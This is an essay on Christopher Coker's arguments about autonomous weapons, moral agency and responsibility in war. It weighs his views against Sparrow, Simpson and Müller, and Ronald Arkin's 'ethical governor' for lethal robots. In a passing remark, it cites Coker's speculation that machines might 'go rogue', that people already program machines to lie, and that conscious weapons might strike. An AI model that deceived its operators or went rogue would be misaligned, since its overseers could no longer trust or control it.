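# Christopher Coker on autonomous weapons, moral agency and responsibility in combat

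## War as "the human thing" and what machines do to the warrior

Christopher Coker (1953–2023) was a British scholar of war who taught international relations at the London School of Economics (LSE) from 1982 until 2019, and afterwards helped to run LSE IDEAS, the school's foreign policy think tank. In the obituary *Christopher Coker*, Henriksen calls him a "phenomenologist of war", meaning that he studied war as people live through it. Of his 27 books, the three most relevant to machines that fight are *Waging War Without Warriors?* (2002), *The Warrior Ethos* (2007) and *Warrior Geeks* (2013). He continued the argument in essays and lectures from 2013 until his death. He held that war is human to its core, that machines may act in it but cannot be responsible for what they do, and that an army that leaves killing to them gives up something that casualty counts don't measure.

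In most of the debate, "autonomous weapon" means a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The laws of war are the international rules on who and what a fighter may attack, and on how much incidental harm to civilians an attack may cause. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does. Soldiers are moral agents, and Coker thought that machines would not be for a long time, if ever.

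He also defined "autonomous" more strictly than most writers on weapons do. In *The Coming of 'Killer Robots'*, Coker (2013) wrote that an autonomous system repairs itself, maintains itself, improves itself by learning, and reproduces itself. He considered reproduction the biggest challenge. Existing machines could do one or another of these things. An aircraft on autopilot steers itself but cannot repair a fault in flight. A communications network can repair itself but not reproduce. A computer virus reproduces, sometimes in ways its programmer did not foresee, but does not learn.

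Nothing on that list concerns targets. The Harpy, an Israeli drone, loiters until a radar system appears and then destroys it without human approval. It meets the ordinary definition of an autonomous weapon but falls far short of Coker's. He cited the Harpy in *War and the coming of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the Torino World Affairs Institute (T.wai), and in the same paragraph acknowledged that nobody had yet built a fully autonomous weapon. He also used the term inconsistently. Elsewhere in the 2013 essay, "autonomous" means only "capable of making decisions themselves". So when Coker says autonomy is some way off, he often means something close to artificial life, and his forecast is no reason to think that weapons that merely pick their own targets are also far off.

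### Why war is "the human thing"

Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the Peloponnesian War, called war *to anthropon*, the human thing. In *Still 'the human thing'?*, Coker (2018) took this as the only definition Thucydides was willing to offer. He argued for accepting it because war reveals something about human nature and also shapes the people who fight. Even brave soldiers may suffer lasting harm from what they do or see, and they can usually understand their enemies and feel compassion for them.

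He then tried to ground the phrase in biology, using four questions that the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen devised for any animal behaviour: how it began, what mechanisms keep it going, how it has developed over time, and what function it serves. Coker applied them to one feature of war, the willingness to die for territory. He thought it began with the defence of scarce resources and ancestral homes. Stories keep it going. Asked why he had enlisted at thirty-seven, the poet Edward Thomas scooped up a handful of English soil and replied, "literally for this". Over time the group worth dying for grew from a tribe of kin into a nation, most of whose members the soldier will never meet. Its function is to restore other citizens' faith in life through one citizen's sacrifice, and to inspire others to fight. Each answer depends on the fighter being able to die and to find a reason for dying.

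Coker's phrase conflates why people go to war with what it is like to fight. Thucydides' history also contains a much-quoted list of motives: fear, honour and interest. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay on unmanned war, notes that Athenian ambassadors say these words to a Spartan assembly, and applies them to what Coker called post-human warfare. Coker accepted that a government that sent only robots into battle could still be acting from all three motives. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of War* (2019), he argued that war would remain the human thing until machines gained self-consciousness, and his 2023 chapter *Thinking about the future of war* concluded that AI would change war's character many years before it changed its nature. The loss he feared was in the fighting itself.

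To describe that loss, he distinguished three sides of war. The instrumental side is war's use as a tool of policy. According to the publisher's summary of *Waging War Without Warriors?*, Coker believed that the West had come to know war only in this form, whereas earlier wars had tested a whole community's will to survive. The existential side is what fighting does for those who fight. In *Debating the Future of War*, Coker (2023) described this as their "empowerment, both material and spiritual". The metaphysical side is sacrifice, "the willingness to die, rather than kill". He wrote that neither a state nor an armed group could wage war without citizens who will put themselves in danger, and he thought Ukraine showed this very clearly.

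Coker ties the metaphysical side of war to dying rather than killing. This matters for autonomous weapons because a machine can kill, perhaps better than a soldier, but has no life to give. A war between machines could therefore serve policy perfectly well and have no metaphysical side.

### What the fighter loses

Coker's warrior lives by a code of courage, sacrifice, restraint and respect for the enemy, by which fighters judge themselves. In *Death of the warrior ethos*, a review of Coker's 2007 book, Durodié (2008) reports that Coker distinguished Achilles, who could butcher opponents with little remorse, from the modern warrior, who is accountable to society. For the same reason, Coker denied that suicide bombers are warriors.

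Machines first remove personal risk from the warrior's work. In *'F15s with Legs'*, an essay on the website of his publisher Hurst, Coker observed that armies now use the name "warrior" for people who spend their days behind screens, far from the dangers once central to war. He quoted an American general who joked, after the loss of a drone over Bosnia in the 1990s, that he hoped many more computer chips would "lay down their lives for their country", when a chip has no life to lose.

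Courage requires risk, since there must be something to fear. Coker saw military robotics as an expression of a wish as old as war, to remove "courage, fear, cruelty and remorse" from it. He seems to have thought that the four could not be separated, so that removing the cruelty, as most people would like to, would mean losing the other three. He wrote that war had been humane at all only because of the human values and emotions that infuse it.

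Comradeship and respect for the enemy depend on a person being on each side of the relationship. Antoine Bousquet, a scholar of international politics, reviewed *Warrior Geeks* in Global Policy's *Book Review*. On his reading, Coker feared a battlefield on which only the network counts and each soldier is one node in it. Nodes exchange data, but they do not stand by a friend or recognise an opponent as someone who runs the same risks. A warrior who loses these bonds also loses the sense of self that Coker described as "an affirmation of their own authenticity as a human being". *Coker on War* (Williams and Ankersen, 2026), a memorial volume edited by two of Coker's former doctoral students, includes a chapter by Bousquet on the subject, "Coker on the Warrior".

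All of this can happen without autonomous weapons. The title of the Hurst essay comes from another American general, who called a soldier under his command an "F-15 with legs", as if the man were a weapons platform. Coker found that drone pilots are also treated as components that might fail. His 2018 article describes systems that track a pilot's brain rhythms, heart rate and eye movements, so that supervisors can "shut off" a stressed pilot and transfer control to someone else.

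Some evidence suggests that the self matters to fighters as much as Coker believed. In *Focalizing Warfighters*, a doctoral thesis at the Swedish Defence University, Smith (2025) concluded from soldiers' own accounts of combat that people are motivated to fight by their sense of self, which they must act to preserve once war comes. Soldiers also need leaders they can regard as worthy, shared skills, and a stock of stories from which they learn how to "read" a battle. This last point is close to Coker's view of storytelling. The thesis explains why people fight, but it does not settle whether anyone should regret a war in which fewer people have to.

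### Has war changed that much?

Adrian Weale, who had been an army officer for 27 years, thought Coker was mourning a change that had not happened. In *The Drone Delusion*, a review of *Warrior Geeks*, he argued that a veteran of the Second World War would recognise most of today's equipment. That veteran might well have seen jet aircraft and remotely guided weapons, benefited from electronic computing, and come under fire from ballistic missiles. Weale called a directed-energy weapon "just another way of making a hole" in an enemy. He thought planning had changed little either. Officers once typed brigade orders on stencils and now write longer ones on laptops. He judged drones "little more than a curiosity" and noted that bomber crews had been remote from their targets long before.

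The judgement on drones looks much weaker now that both sides in Ukraine use them in enormous numbers. But the same war has also kept infantry in trenches under shellfire, in conditions a veteran of 1944 would recognise. Coker himself conceded in 2013 that robotics was progressing with painful slowness.

Coker has an answer to Weale's point about bombers. Wartime bomber crews could not see the people beneath them, but thousands of airmen died over Germany. A drone pilot in Nevada is both distant and safe, and the safety matters because Coker's argument rests on the willingness to die. Weale also describes weapons only by what they do to the enemy. Coker would have called that the instrumental view, which he criticized for leaving out the person holding the weapon.

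Durodié accepted that something had been lost but thought Coker had reversed cause and effect, because societies that have lost confidence in humanity turn to technology to fill the gap. If so, banning a weapon would not bring the warrior back. Historians raise a different objection to this sort of writing. In *Collections* (2021), a blog series, the historian Bret Devereaux argues against the idea of a "universal warrior" whose experience or values stay the same in every age. This criticism applies to Coker when he speaks of a common genealogy from Achilles to Audie Murphy, the most decorated American soldier, but less so when he insists that the modern warrior, unlike Achilles, answers to society.

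The strongest objection is that machines can save lives. If a robot clears a building in a soldier's place, the soldier loses a chance to show courage, but he goes home, and few families would wish he had gone in instead. *Drones and Robots* (2018), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of War*, argues that drone campaigns look much more humane than the grand battles of the past, with their shocking death tolls, and that the arguments for special worry about "killer robots" are weak. The chapter adds that such weapons bring a better fit between who is morally responsible and who is vulnerable to defensive force.

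The self-realisation a willing fighter gains from danger is a poor reason for exposing a conscript to it, let alone a bystander. Kennedy-Pipe and Rogers (2024), in *On the complexities of Christopher Coker and Nicholas Rengger*, acknowledge Coker's reputation as a conservative locked into an outmoded view of war as heroic, but argue that he deserves rereading. That reputation would be fair if the warrior's fulfilment were Coker's only argument.

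Coker also claimed that human emotion is what has kept war humane. That claim concerns victims as well as fighters, and it can be tested; the roboticist Ronald Arkin has based a research programme on the opposite view. Bousquet also saw that Coker's case does not depend on the warrior. He wrote that readers who find the warrior too martial and aristocratic to mourn should still consider what it means to pass decisions to machines.

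### Drone crews and moral de-skilling

Drone pilots are a partial test of what machines do to the warrior, because they still make the decisions but are no longer in danger. Some observers feared that life at a screen would cause moral de-skilling, the decay of moral judgement through disuse, and teach drone crews to treat war as a computer game. In a July 2023 essay, written shortly before his death, Coker said that this "hasn't happened."

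He offered no evidence, but there is some. Physical distance is a poor guide to what a crew sees. *The War You Never Leave* (2025) describes crews who must keep watching the target after a strike, as bleeding survivors are carried away and the dead are wrapped in blankets. *The Distance Paradox*, a study of crews who fly the Reaper drone, refers to "visual intimacy" and the "re-humanising" of targets.

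The figures on mental health are harder to interpret. *The War You Never Leave* cites a survey in which 4.3 per cent of participating US Air Force drone operators reported moderate to severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress. That is below the 10 to 18 per cent among troops returning from deployment, but well above the rate of under 1 per cent in military records. Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026) quotes a 2023 literature review that found more psychiatric symptoms in general among drone crews than among crews of conventional military aircraft. Both results can be true, since one comparison is with returning troops and the other with aircrew. Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to study the issue again, and DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) reported that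 the study's scope includes burnout and moral injury.

Moral injury is the condition that bears on Coker's remark. Post-traumatic stress and burnout are forms of distress that night shifts and fatigue can aggravate, and they reveal little about anyone's judgement. People suffer moral injury when their own actions violate their deeply held values, so a pilot whose moral sense had withered would not experience it. Reports of moral injury among drone crews therefore support Coker's statement, although nobody has yet shown how common it is or compared the quality of the crews' decisions with that of other aircrew.

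The same evidence is awkward for his larger argument. Drone crews no longer face bodily risk but still feel remorse and empathy, so the qualities he grouped together can exist separately. Other soldiers, however, still tied honour to danger. When the Pentagon introduced a Distinguished Warfare Medal for drone operators in 2013, troops called it the "Nintendo Medal", and the Pentagon soon cancelled it.

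But a drone crew has to look at what it does, whereas nobody has to look when a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. The crews' record is therefore no reason to expect conscience to survive the use of such weapons. Coker himself had a different worry by then. In the 2023 essay, he wrote that people who work closely with computers may "begin to think like them".

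## Why Coker held that robots are not moral agents, and who then answers for a killing

In the T.wai essay, which appeared in Italian in the institute's periodical *Human Security* in July 2018, Coker gave his fullest account of how people and computers think differently. He wrote that even the most sophisticated machines will for some time remain "actors, not agents". In his usage, an actor has effects in war, while an agent also has intentions and purposes, and other people can ask it to answer for what it does. He called machines actors because they have no motives of their own, have no purposes, and decide logically where people decide rationally.

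### No motives and no purposes

Coker held that human intelligence serves motives. Natural selection gave people emotions, instincts and drives, and people have to balance their goals against the need to stay alive. A machine has no innate desire to keep existing, so Coker called its intelligence "direction-less".

He drew a social consequence from this, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "orders of intentionality", which count how deeply beliefs about other minds are nested. By Coker's count, a sentry's belief that a stranger knows the password involves one order. A belief that the stranger believes the sentry knows it involves two. A belief about what the stranger thinks the sentry's captain believes involves three, and people manage three every day. Coker reasoned that nobody ascribes intentions to a machine, so nobody needs to think about it in this way, and it cannot take part in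 social life.

That step is weaker, because it concerns what people believe about machines, and people attribute a good deal to them. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in defence of blaming machines, describes a 2012 experiment with a robot called Robovie. Experimenters controlling Robovie from out of sight had it judge a game in which participants had to find seven items, and insist that they had found only five, whatever the real number. Many argued with it, and 65 per cent later held it accountable to some degree, whereas nobody held a vending machine accountable. People's willingness to blame a machine does not make it an agent, and by the same reasoning, their unwillingness to treat it as a social partner is no evidence that it isn't an agent.

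Coker's point about purpose does not have this weakness. A soldier can ask what he is doing on a battlefield, why he is taking risks, and whether he would die for a religion, a country or a family. Coker called such questions teleological, meaning they concern purposes. He thought people want above all to be useful, and cited young jihadists who give up their individuality in the hope of serving others. The Italian version adds Saul Bellow's character Augie March, who begs the world to use him, as long as it is not for nothing.

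Many soldiers have no such purpose. A bored conscript who thinks the war is pointless is still responsible if he shoots a prisoner. Responsibility must therefore depend on the ability to ask what the war is for, whether or not the soldier has found an answer. Coker claims that machines lack this ability.

### Logical and rational decisions

Coker used "logical" to mean applying a rule the same way every time, and "rational" to mean weighing goods that conflict, such as winning and acting correctly, when there may be no single right answer. People build machines to be logical because they are bad at it themselves. He wrote that a robot "would take the same decision over and over again". For people, living ethically means right conduct, for instance towards prisoners of war, and refusing to act against their conscience. Coker feared that ethics itself would change if people came to judge human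 beings by the machine's standard of consistency, which is clearer in the Italian text than in the English one.

In his 2018 article, Coker borrowed another distinction from Dennett, between "competence" and "comprehension". A smart lift plans its own trajectories, saves energy and adjusts its speed to spare passengers discomfort, without understanding what discomfort is. A weapon could likewise distinguish a hospital from a barracks with great accuracy without understanding why the difference matters. Dennett's distinction describes existing machines, however, and he thought that future robots might be capable of moral agency.

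The picture of the perfectly consistent machine suits a program that follows fixed rules much better than one that learns. Coker himself undercut it when he credited AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, with learning creative strategies from experience. According to the Gradient essay, a chess program trained by trial and error learns to respond to factors such as material advantage and the safety of the king when choosing its moves, and may revise those responses after further feedback. A weapon that kept learning in this way could spare a target one day and attack an identical one the next.

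Coker's claim is therefore wrong as a description of how machines behave if they keep learning in use. This should worry a commander who wanted machines for their consistency.

A machine that can change its decisions is not necessarily an agent, because changing a decision is different from weighing one good against another. A chess program that drops an opening after a run of defeats still has the goal its programmers gave it, which is to win. A rational decision in Coker's sense would include judging whether winning is worth what would be sacrificed for it, and the program has not done that.

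### The body and the burden of choice

Coker had already reached the same conclusion with a different argument in *Warrior Geeks*. According to Bousquet's review in Global Policy, he argued that true moral agency needs a body and grows out of emotion, empathy and imagination, which no artificial intelligence of the time could begin to emulate. Above all, Coker argued, moral agency is a burden, because no rule settles a real dilemma and a person has to commit to one course and bear responsibility for that choice. He cited Jean-Paul Sartre's remark that people are "condemned to be free".

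The two arguments overlap. In the T.wai essay, motives come from natural selection, which shaped creatures that can die, so the claim that machines lack motives is partly a claim about bodies. And the burden of choice is how a rational decision feels to the person who has to make it.

But either argument could fail without the other. A robot that avoided damage and looked for power when its battery ran low would have a body and something like a drive to survive, but no empathy. A program without a body might one day weigh conflicting goods for the sake of ends it had set itself. It would then meet the T.wai essay's criteria of purpose and rational decision, but not those of *Warrior Geeks*. Coker needs only one of the arguments to deny that today's robots are moral agents. He didn't choose between them, though the choice could determine whether a future machine counts as one.

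Coker did not think that the body had to be flesh. In his 2013 essay on killer robots, he described machines whose legs each learn separately how to move, until the whole robot can cross a room. He suggested that cognition, and perhaps even consciousness, might emerge in the same way, since consciousness needs only "a reliable interface" with the world. This makes embodiment look like an engineering problem. In *The future of war*, published in The Spectator in 2018, Coker wrote that machine intelligence without embodiment "may be quite dumb", and that the real danger might lie in handing such machines more and more key decisions.

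### Hammers, horses and machines that wake up

In the 2018 academic article, Coker denied that machines are "intentional agents" at all, or that horses are agents "in the way that we are". The article also used a broader idea of agency that seems at first to contradict this. Coker took it from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, for whom agency is whatever permits an outcome, makes it easier or rules it out. Hammers and account books share in this kind of agency without needing intentions, because nobody can hammer in a nail without a hammer or run a company without bookkeeping.

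Coker used the word "agency" in two senses. In Latour's sense, a thing has agency if it makes a difference to what happens. In the intentional sense, it has agency only if it acts on beliefs and purposes. A machine can have agency in the first sense but not the second, and Coker called such a machine an actor.

Latour placed agency in the association between people and their tools, whereas Coker wrote that horses and machines have "enhanced our own agency", which leaves it with the human being. Coker needs that reading to keep responsibility with people. If a soldier, a sensor and a piece of software shared agency in the full sense, they would also share the blame, but the sensor and the software cannot bear any.

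War horses are a bigger problem for Coker's argument than Latour is. Coker described how riders had long turned the horse's instinct to flee into a directed charge. A horse has a body, feels fear and wants to live, and Coker accepted that animals are conscious and have a fairly complex emotional life. Yet nobody would try a horse for trampling a prisoner. By Coker's own account, then, motives, a body, emotion and consciousness are not enough for moral agency, so his case that robots lack it has to rest on purpose and rational choice.

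This complicates Coker's condition that the whole argument holds until machines become conscious. The T.wai essay ends by reserving peacemaking for human beings "until the day the machines wake up". If waking up means only that the machine feels something, it might be no more responsible than the horse. In the 2019 article, Coker made the condition self-consciousness. This stricter condition serves his argument better, because a being that is aware of itself can at least ask why it is fighting.

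He had no test for either. In the 2018 article, he conceded that nobody knows what consciousness is. He described one theory, that consciousness is how information feels when a system processes it in certain complex ways. He compared this to the way the arrangement of atoms, rather than their type, makes something a solid or a liquid. He also imagined that conscious weapons might go on strike. In 2013 he bet that robots would share their thoughts with people within thirty years, but by 2018 he considered thinking machines "a long way off" and noted that some scientists expected them never to arrive.

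### Who answers for a killing

Coker wrote only briefly about whether a robot itself can be responsible. In the T.wai essay, he said that people have moral standing because they are responsible for the decisions they take, and that a robot would have no such standing. So if a robot kills wrongfully, either a person is responsible for the killing or nobody is.

In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for some killings by autonomous weapons. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller 2015) sets out his argument before attacking it. Sparrow imagined an aircraft, directed by an artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. He thought it wrong to blame the designers, because they built the system to learn and can no longer predict or control what it does. He also thought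 it wrong to blame the commander, who gave no such order, because officers are not to blame when a subordinate disobeys. Punishing the machine, he argued, makes no sense unless it can suffer. If it could, its life would matter too, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would have no moral advantage. Writers on the subject call this lack of anyone to hold responsible a responsibility gap. Since the laws of war require someone to be responsible for killings, Sparrow concluded that armies must not use such weapons.

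Coker and Sparrow agree that the machine is not to blame, but they have different machines in mind. Sparrow imagines an aircraft that acts for reasons of its own, and he thinks this excuses the people behind it. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who have too much will of their own to be instruments but lack the judgement to be fully responsible. Coker's machine has no ends of its own. If he was right, it excuses a commander no more than a landmine would, and Sparrow's responsibility gap does not arise.

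Coker's argument does not rule out another version of the responsibility gap, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias traced to unpredictability. A system that adapts to its surroundings may do something that nobody could have foreseen, even if it has no purposes.

#### Blaming the people in charge

Simpson and Müller deny that people are excused when the killer they use is only partly a moral agent. When abducted children kill for the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group in central Africa, its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who armed the children are responsible. Giving a dangerous task to someone unfit for it is negligent, and those who do so are responsible for what follows.

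Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, reaches a similar conclusion through command responsibility, the principle that commanders answer for how their troops use violence. His main example is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and six-year-old sister. The army had waived his criminal record to enlist him. At a screening for combat stress he said four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and his superiors kept him on duty. Schieman blames Green, but also blames the chain of command for fielding a man who could not kill discriminately. Officers who field a weapon with the same defect would be to blame in the same way, but the weapon itself would bear none of the blame.

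Green showed his superiors ample warning signs, but a weapon that has passed all its tests may show none. Schieman accepts that new weapons will demand more foresight and competence from commanders than older ones did. His example of Green also raises a difficulty for *Warrior Geeks*. The army eventually diagnosed Green with an antisocial personality disorder. If moral agency depends on empathy, a man with very little of it should be less to blame, but hardly anyone thinks Green was less to blame.

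#### Permitted error rates

Sometimes a civilian will die even though everyone has done their job. Simpson and Müller think that nobody may be to blame in such a case, and that this is acceptable. They use the example of a bridge, whose "tolerance level" is the degree of reliability it ought to have, given what it costs to build and what happens if it fails. If a seven-ton truck brings down a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is to blame, and if the bridge falls because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is. But if it falls in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to build for that flood was better spent elsewhere.

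Weapons would have a tolerance level too. Regulators would set it, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapon only in the conditions it allowed for. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Apart from such failures, it might be morally permissible to use a robot that attacked, say, one non-combatant for every hundred combatants.

Simpson and Müller hold that armies may use robots only under two conditions. A civilian must face a lower risk of unjust death when the enemy's force includes robots than when it is all human, and the risk with robots must be as low as the technology allows.

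They then ask whether this is fair, since the robots' owners take their own soldiers out of danger and leave the remaining risk to the other side's civilians. Suppose each of 20 million people runs a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, which makes 40 expected deaths. One policy lowers the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. Expected deaths fall to 11, but the policy is objectionable because a million people face more danger for the sake of the rest. A second policy removes the risk for 10 million people and halves it for the others, which leaves 10 expected deaths and makes nobody worse off. Robots that meet the condition *r*₂ < *r*₁ are like the second policy, so civilians have reason to accept them.

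The flood is a poor model for most of the killings people worry about. A weapon that mistakes a farmer for a fighter in ordinary conditions has failed at the task it was built for. Simpson and Müller's other example, the malaria drug mefloquine, fits better. If the acceptable rate of hallucinations is 1 in 1,000 patients, one patient's hallucination cannot show whether the drug meets the standard. The company may owe that patient compensation even though it did nothing wrong. Likewise, a bereaved family could receive money and an explanation of error rates but have nobody to accuse.

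Coker would probably have disliked this, since he wrote that living ethically has never been about "optimising the good". But the laws of war already permit some incidental civilian deaths when humans make the decisions, so he would have had to explain why fewer deaths from machine error would be worse.

#### Blaming the robot, or the institution

The Gradient essay proposes that future robots could themselves be blameworthy. A robot useful in war would have to tell combatants from non-combatants and correct its mistakes. It would therefore need "machine guilt": a way to register that it had done wrong, a measure of how serious the wrong was, and a way for both to change its later choices. It would feel no pain, and its moral abilities would cover only its military tasks.

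Such a mechanism might well make a robot safer. In Coker's view, though, it is another case of competence without comprehension. The robot would adjust its behaviour after criticism as a thermostat adjusts to a change in temperature, only with far more skill. The two sides disagree about whether that greater skill could ever amount to owning a decision, and the essay acknowledges that such robots are a long way from existing.

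Blame can also fall on institutions. States and armies have purposes and can review them, and people regularly treat them as having duties. A state that fields a badly tested weapon might owe reparations even if no single official did anything bad enough to deserve prison. This would fill part of the gap in responsibility, but it raises another difficulty for the argument from embodiment, because a defence ministry has no body and feels no empathy. Coker could reply that institutions are responsible only through the people in them. But if they are responsible in their own right, responsibility does not require a body. Today's machines would still not be responsible, because they cannot reflect on and revise their own aims as a state can.

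Coker wrote very little about which person should be blamed. The T.wai essay says that the danger from machines will depend on how much leeway people give them. In the 2018 article, he wrote that if machines go rogue in the near future, "we may only have ourselves to blame", and noted that people were already programming machines to lie. That "we" could mean the programmer, the officer who launched the weapon, the minister who bought it or the public that paid for it. He told readers of The Spectator that a robot's conscience would depend on who programmed it, "you or the Russians", but he never said how to divide the blame among the people on either side.

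## Ronald Arkin's case for law-abiding machines, and Coker's answer

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, agreed with Coker that a robot cannot take the blame for a killing. He told Dabringer (2010), in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, that if an autonomous robot acts illegally, people will always be at fault, from the user and the commander to the politicians and scientists. But he thought armies might one day have good reason to use such robots, because soldiers often behave badly.

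In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2014), the essay Coker quoted, Arkin considers whether robots could obey the laws of war as well as soldiers do without reproducing all of human morality. His claim is about behaviour, so a robot that never shot a prisoner would satisfy him even if it had no concept of a prisoner.

### What soldiers do

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin starts from the fact that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A soldier who can't tell whether a person in a doorway is armed may shoot first, because waiting could kill him. A robot can wait, and its commander can sacrifice it. It also feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Arkin expected future robots to have better sensors than people, to combine information faster, and to report crimes by the soldiers beside them.

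Arkin also pointed to "scenario fulfilment", a psychological pattern in which people under stress fit new information into the story they already believe and neglect whatever contradicts it. He cited the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a case in which this probably played a part.

Much of Arkin's evidence about soldiers came from a US Army survey in Iraq. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that a team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines between August and October 2006, and held focus groups. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated non-combatants by unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so as those with low levels.

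The answers about attitudes were worse. According to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. More than a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade. Arkin also noted that 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. This is uncomfortable for Coker, who prized comradeship, because loyalty is a likely reason for not reporting them.

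The survey supports Arkin on anger but offers less evidence about killing. He defined an atrocity as the killing of a non-combatant, but the survey's questions about the troops' own conduct concerned insults, damage to property and blows. These troops were also fighting insurgents among civilians. Arkin told Dabringer that he was not proposing his robots for counterinsurgency, or for any place with a significant civilian population. He meant them for open, declared war, in which civilians have been warned of a possible attack. His best evidence of human failure therefore comes from a kind of war in which he would not use the robots.

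Soldiers can also improve. Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, studied an American brigade in Iraq whose officers and sergeants led discussions of 60 to 90 minutes about clips from films such as *Platoon*. The researchers compared anonymous answers from 397 soldiers before the training and 421 soldiers a few months after it. The share who said they had damaged property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5.0 per cent, and the share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. Reports of hitting and kicking fell from 6.1 to 3.3 per cent, but that drop could be due to chance.

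Soldiers were not assigned to the training at random, so something else may explain part of the change. But the second group had seen somewhat more combat, the strongest predictor of misconduct, which would normally have made its answers worse. Arkin's robots would have to do better than trained soldiers like these, not just the troops of 2006.

Arkin's article contains some evidence for Coker's view that human feeling has kept war humane. It cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15 per cent of 400 American soldiers interviewed in the Second World War had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Historians dispute the figure, but if there is any truth in it, soldiers feel reluctance to kill as well as rage, and a machine without emotions would lack both.

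### How the ethical governor works

The central part of Arkin's design is the ethical governor, software that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an action and the part that carries it out. He told Dabringer that he modeled it on James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine from destroying itself or its surroundings, and not on the human mind. The governor must ensure that the robot never carries out a lethal action that would break the rules. If the robot proposes such an action, the governor replaces it with a "null response", and the robot does not fire.

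The rules take the form of constraints. A prohibition specifies when the robot must not fire, and an obligation specifies when its orders require it to. Prohibitions from the laws of war sit in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without a special two-key permission. The rules of engagement, the orders on when force is allowed in a particular mission, sit in a short-term memory. Each constraint has a logical form, such as "target identified AND target near a cultural landmark". Before a shot, the software works through four steps:

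1. It compares the certainty of the target's identification, λ, with a threshold, τ, that someone has set before the mission. If λ is too low, the robot may not fire, but it can move to get a better view.
2. It tests every active prohibition. If even one applies, it blocks the shot and reports which one.
3. It tests the obligations. At least one must apply, because a lawful target is not enough: the orders must require the attack.
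4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least incidental harm, and checks that harm against the target's importance. For a target rated 2 out of 5, only low collateral damage is acceptable. For a 5, high damage is.

Arkin and two colleagues tested a prototype on a simulated drone. In one run, enemy soldiers had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery, inside the zone where the drone's orders allowed attacks. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another run, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building, and accepted one that might kill the people in the taxi.

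The team had made up the weapon data and the table of acceptable damage for the demonstration. More importantly, both runs began with the drone having correctly identified its target, which the team acknowledged was a major assumption of the research. The runs showed that the logic worked with correct information, but did not test whether a robot could obtain that information.

Briggs's course slides, *Governing Lethal Behavior* (2010), list three other components. One builds ethical limits into the behaviours that propose actions, so that the governor has less to block. Another, the ethical adapter, makes the robot less willing to use force after it has done wrong. MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* quotes Arkin's summary, in which the adapter relies on "affective functions", meaning simulated emotions. Of these, Arkin chose to study guilt as a way to reduce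 unintended harm.

The last component, the responsibility advisor, shows operators before a mission what they will be responsible for. The governor's program can permit a lethal action only while someone has authorised lethal force and assumed responsibility for it. Coker never said which person should be blamed, but this component at least identifies one. It does not close the responsibility gap, since people can accept responsibility for a weapon whose errors they could not have foreseen.

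### What Coker conceded

Coker accepted most of this diagnosis. In the T.wai essay, he listed ways people already lose control in war: revenge attacks, dehumanisation of the enemy, inexperienced or poorly trained troops, unclear orders, and pleasure in killing. Arkin's list of the causes of war crimes includes all of them in much the same words. Coker also quoted Arkin's remark that "simply being human is the weakest point of the kill chain". He conceded that machines would not be prone to scenario fulfilment and would probably outperform people where "bounded morality" applies.

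Arkin and Coker understood "bounded morality" differently. In *Counterpoint*, Arkin defines it as keeping to moral standards in the situations for which engineers have designed a system. His examples are clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding a perimeter. For Arkin, then, the boundary is a limit on the machine. Coker explained the idea through human weakness, saying that the situations people find themselves in encourage them to act immorally, whereas a machine has no fight-or-flight reflex.

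Coker reads the concession as going further than Arkin's claim. Arkin would not have sent a robot to patrol a village where a bomb has just killed a soldier's friend and any passer-by might be the bomber, yet that may be where the pressure on soldiers is greatest.

Coker may also have conceded too much on scenario fulfilment. The governor works out its evidence afresh each time the robot proposes an action, so it isn't biased towards an earlier interpretation. But if the sensors mistake a farmer's spade for a rifle, they may well repeat the mistake on the next pass and give the governor the same wrong evidence. In his 2018 article, Coker wondered whether the hopes for such machines were "a typical case of wishful thinking".

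### A wounded fighter with a rifle in reach

A wounded fighter might be slumped against a wall with his hands half raised and his rifle within reach. The laws of war protect him if he clearly shows that he wants to surrender, or if he is too badly wounded to defend himself, as long as he does nothing hostile.

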